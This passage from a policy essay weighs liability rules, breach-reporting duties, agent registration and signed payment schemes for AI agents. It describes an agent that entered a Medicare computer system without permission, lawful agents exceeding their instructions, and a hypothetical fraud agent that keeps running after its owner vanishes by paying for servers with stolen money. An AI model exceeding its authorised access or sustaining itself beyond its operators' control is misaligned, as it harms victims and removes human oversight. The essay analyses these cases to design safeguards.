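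Under strict liability, the deployer pays in either case. It has the same reason to spend the $20,000, but it also has to count the remaining $10,000 when deciding whether to use the agent. A clinic that saved only $8,000 a year with the agent would stop using it. That is the right result if the risk estimate is accurate, but patients lose out if the estimate is too high.

Strict liability also means the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Services Australia could hardly have shown what precautions were reasonable for an experimental agent when OpenAI held the records. This is a good reason to make liability strict, at least when an agent enters someone else's computer without permission. For ordinary mistakes, such as quoting a customer the wrong price, negligence and contract law may be enough. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website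 chatbot gave a passenger.

Either kind of liability could fall on the user, the developer or both. The user chooses the task and the tools, while the developer decides how the model behaves. OpenAI was both user and developer in the Medicare breach. In other cases the user may be a small business that is unable to pay for the damage. A legislature might therefore require insurance or let victims claim from the developer as well, though neither measure would make the seller in country B pay.

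### Reporting by model providers

Liability alone gives a company a reason not to look for breaches that nobody else has noticed. A reporting duty with a deadline would counter this, especially if companies that report promptly pay lower penalties. OpenAI took 29 days to report a breach it had already documented, while American phone carriers that receive calls from abroad must answer investigators within 24 hours.

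Existing law leaves gaps. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Reports could also help with crimes that span several countries, if authorities shared them. A provider that found one account behind 17 extortion attempts could alert all the victims at once. Anthropic already shares intelligence voluntarily where it considers this appropriate. A broad legal duty to report would require providers to search lawful users' private conversations, and could lead them to report security researchers for legitimate work. A duty limited to completed breaches would intrude less than one covering every suspicious request.

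For lawful agents that exceed their instructions, the best-supported approach is to hold whoever deploys the agent liable and to require quick reporting of breaches. This probably reaches the right party, since lawful companies have offices and assets. It is unclear whether strict liability would prevent more breaches than a negligence standard, because few courts have dealt with agents.

### Registering agents and their payments

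Even an operator within the law's reach may be hard to identify from an agent's actions. Hadfield proposes that governments require agents to register, much as companies do. A public record would link each agent to a person or business legally responsible for it and list an address for serving legal papers. She compares this to the rule that a bank must check a company's registration before opening an account for it.

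Firms that deal with agents would do most of the enforcing. If a supplier faced a penalty for trading with an unregistered agent, it would check the register before signing a contract. A regulator could then revoke the registration of an agent that had broken the law, and lawful firms would have to stop dealing with it. The regulator could therefore bind foreign operators who wanted access to the market without having to arrest them.

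A register of agents, like the American database of phone carriers, would work only where the other party checks it. The retired teacher who answers the phone will not ask the caller for a registration number, and an intruder does not request access. Offenders could register through shell companies or use a registered agent under stolen credentials, while small businesses would have to keep their entries up to date.

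Hadfield also thinks agents may eventually need to be able to sue and be sued, because tracing every transaction to a human is costly and users can't foresee everything an agent does. Such agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Otherwise an offender could put a risky business in the name of an agent with an empty account and then abandon it, as people do with shell companies.

Payment schemes can serve some of the same purposes with less law. Mastercard, Visa and Google announced schemes for agent payments in 2025. In Google's scheme, the user digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy, and the shop and card company can check it. If a user authorises a flight for up to $300 and the agent tries to spend $900, the payment firm can refuse the payment. The signed statement also records what the user intended, which would help a court decide who should bear a loss.

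Registration and signed payments protect users from their own agents better than they protect victims from criminals, because a fraud agent mostly needs to receive money and can ask a victim for an ordinary bank transfer or cryptocurrency. They are therefore most useful for lawful agents that buy and sell. No country has yet tested compulsory registration widely enough to show whether the benefits justify the paperwork.

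### When no operator can be reached

An agent can have no reachable operator because its owner is hidden, has died or has stopped paying attention. Suppose someone gives a fraud agent a cryptocurrency wallet, rents a server anonymously and disappears. The agent keeps calling people and pays its bills with the money it steals. Country A has nobody to arrest for running the agent. It could try to prosecute the programmer, but the case against Tornado Cash's developers shows how difficult that is when the programmer no longer controls the software.

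Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, the agent depends on a paid service. At $30 an hour for an eight-chip server, a wallet holding $10,000 would last about two weeks without new income. A host that checked its customers could identify the account or switch it off, and an exchange or stablecoin issuer could stop some of the money. But the agent could replace these companies more easily than its victims' banks and phone companies, which can reduce its income wherever it is running. If it used a small model on hijacked computers, as botnets do, there would be no rented server to shut off, and the duties of the victims' banks and phone companies would matter even more.

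Only rules on enabling services can bind anyone in this case. The best combination is a duty on hosts to act on complaints, controls on cryptocurrency payments, and the same refund and call-screening duties that work against other fraud. Requiring identity checks for everyone who rents a server would burden many honest customers and miss hosts in havens. Confidence is lowest for this case because it is hypothetical and the evidence comes from services that people were still running.
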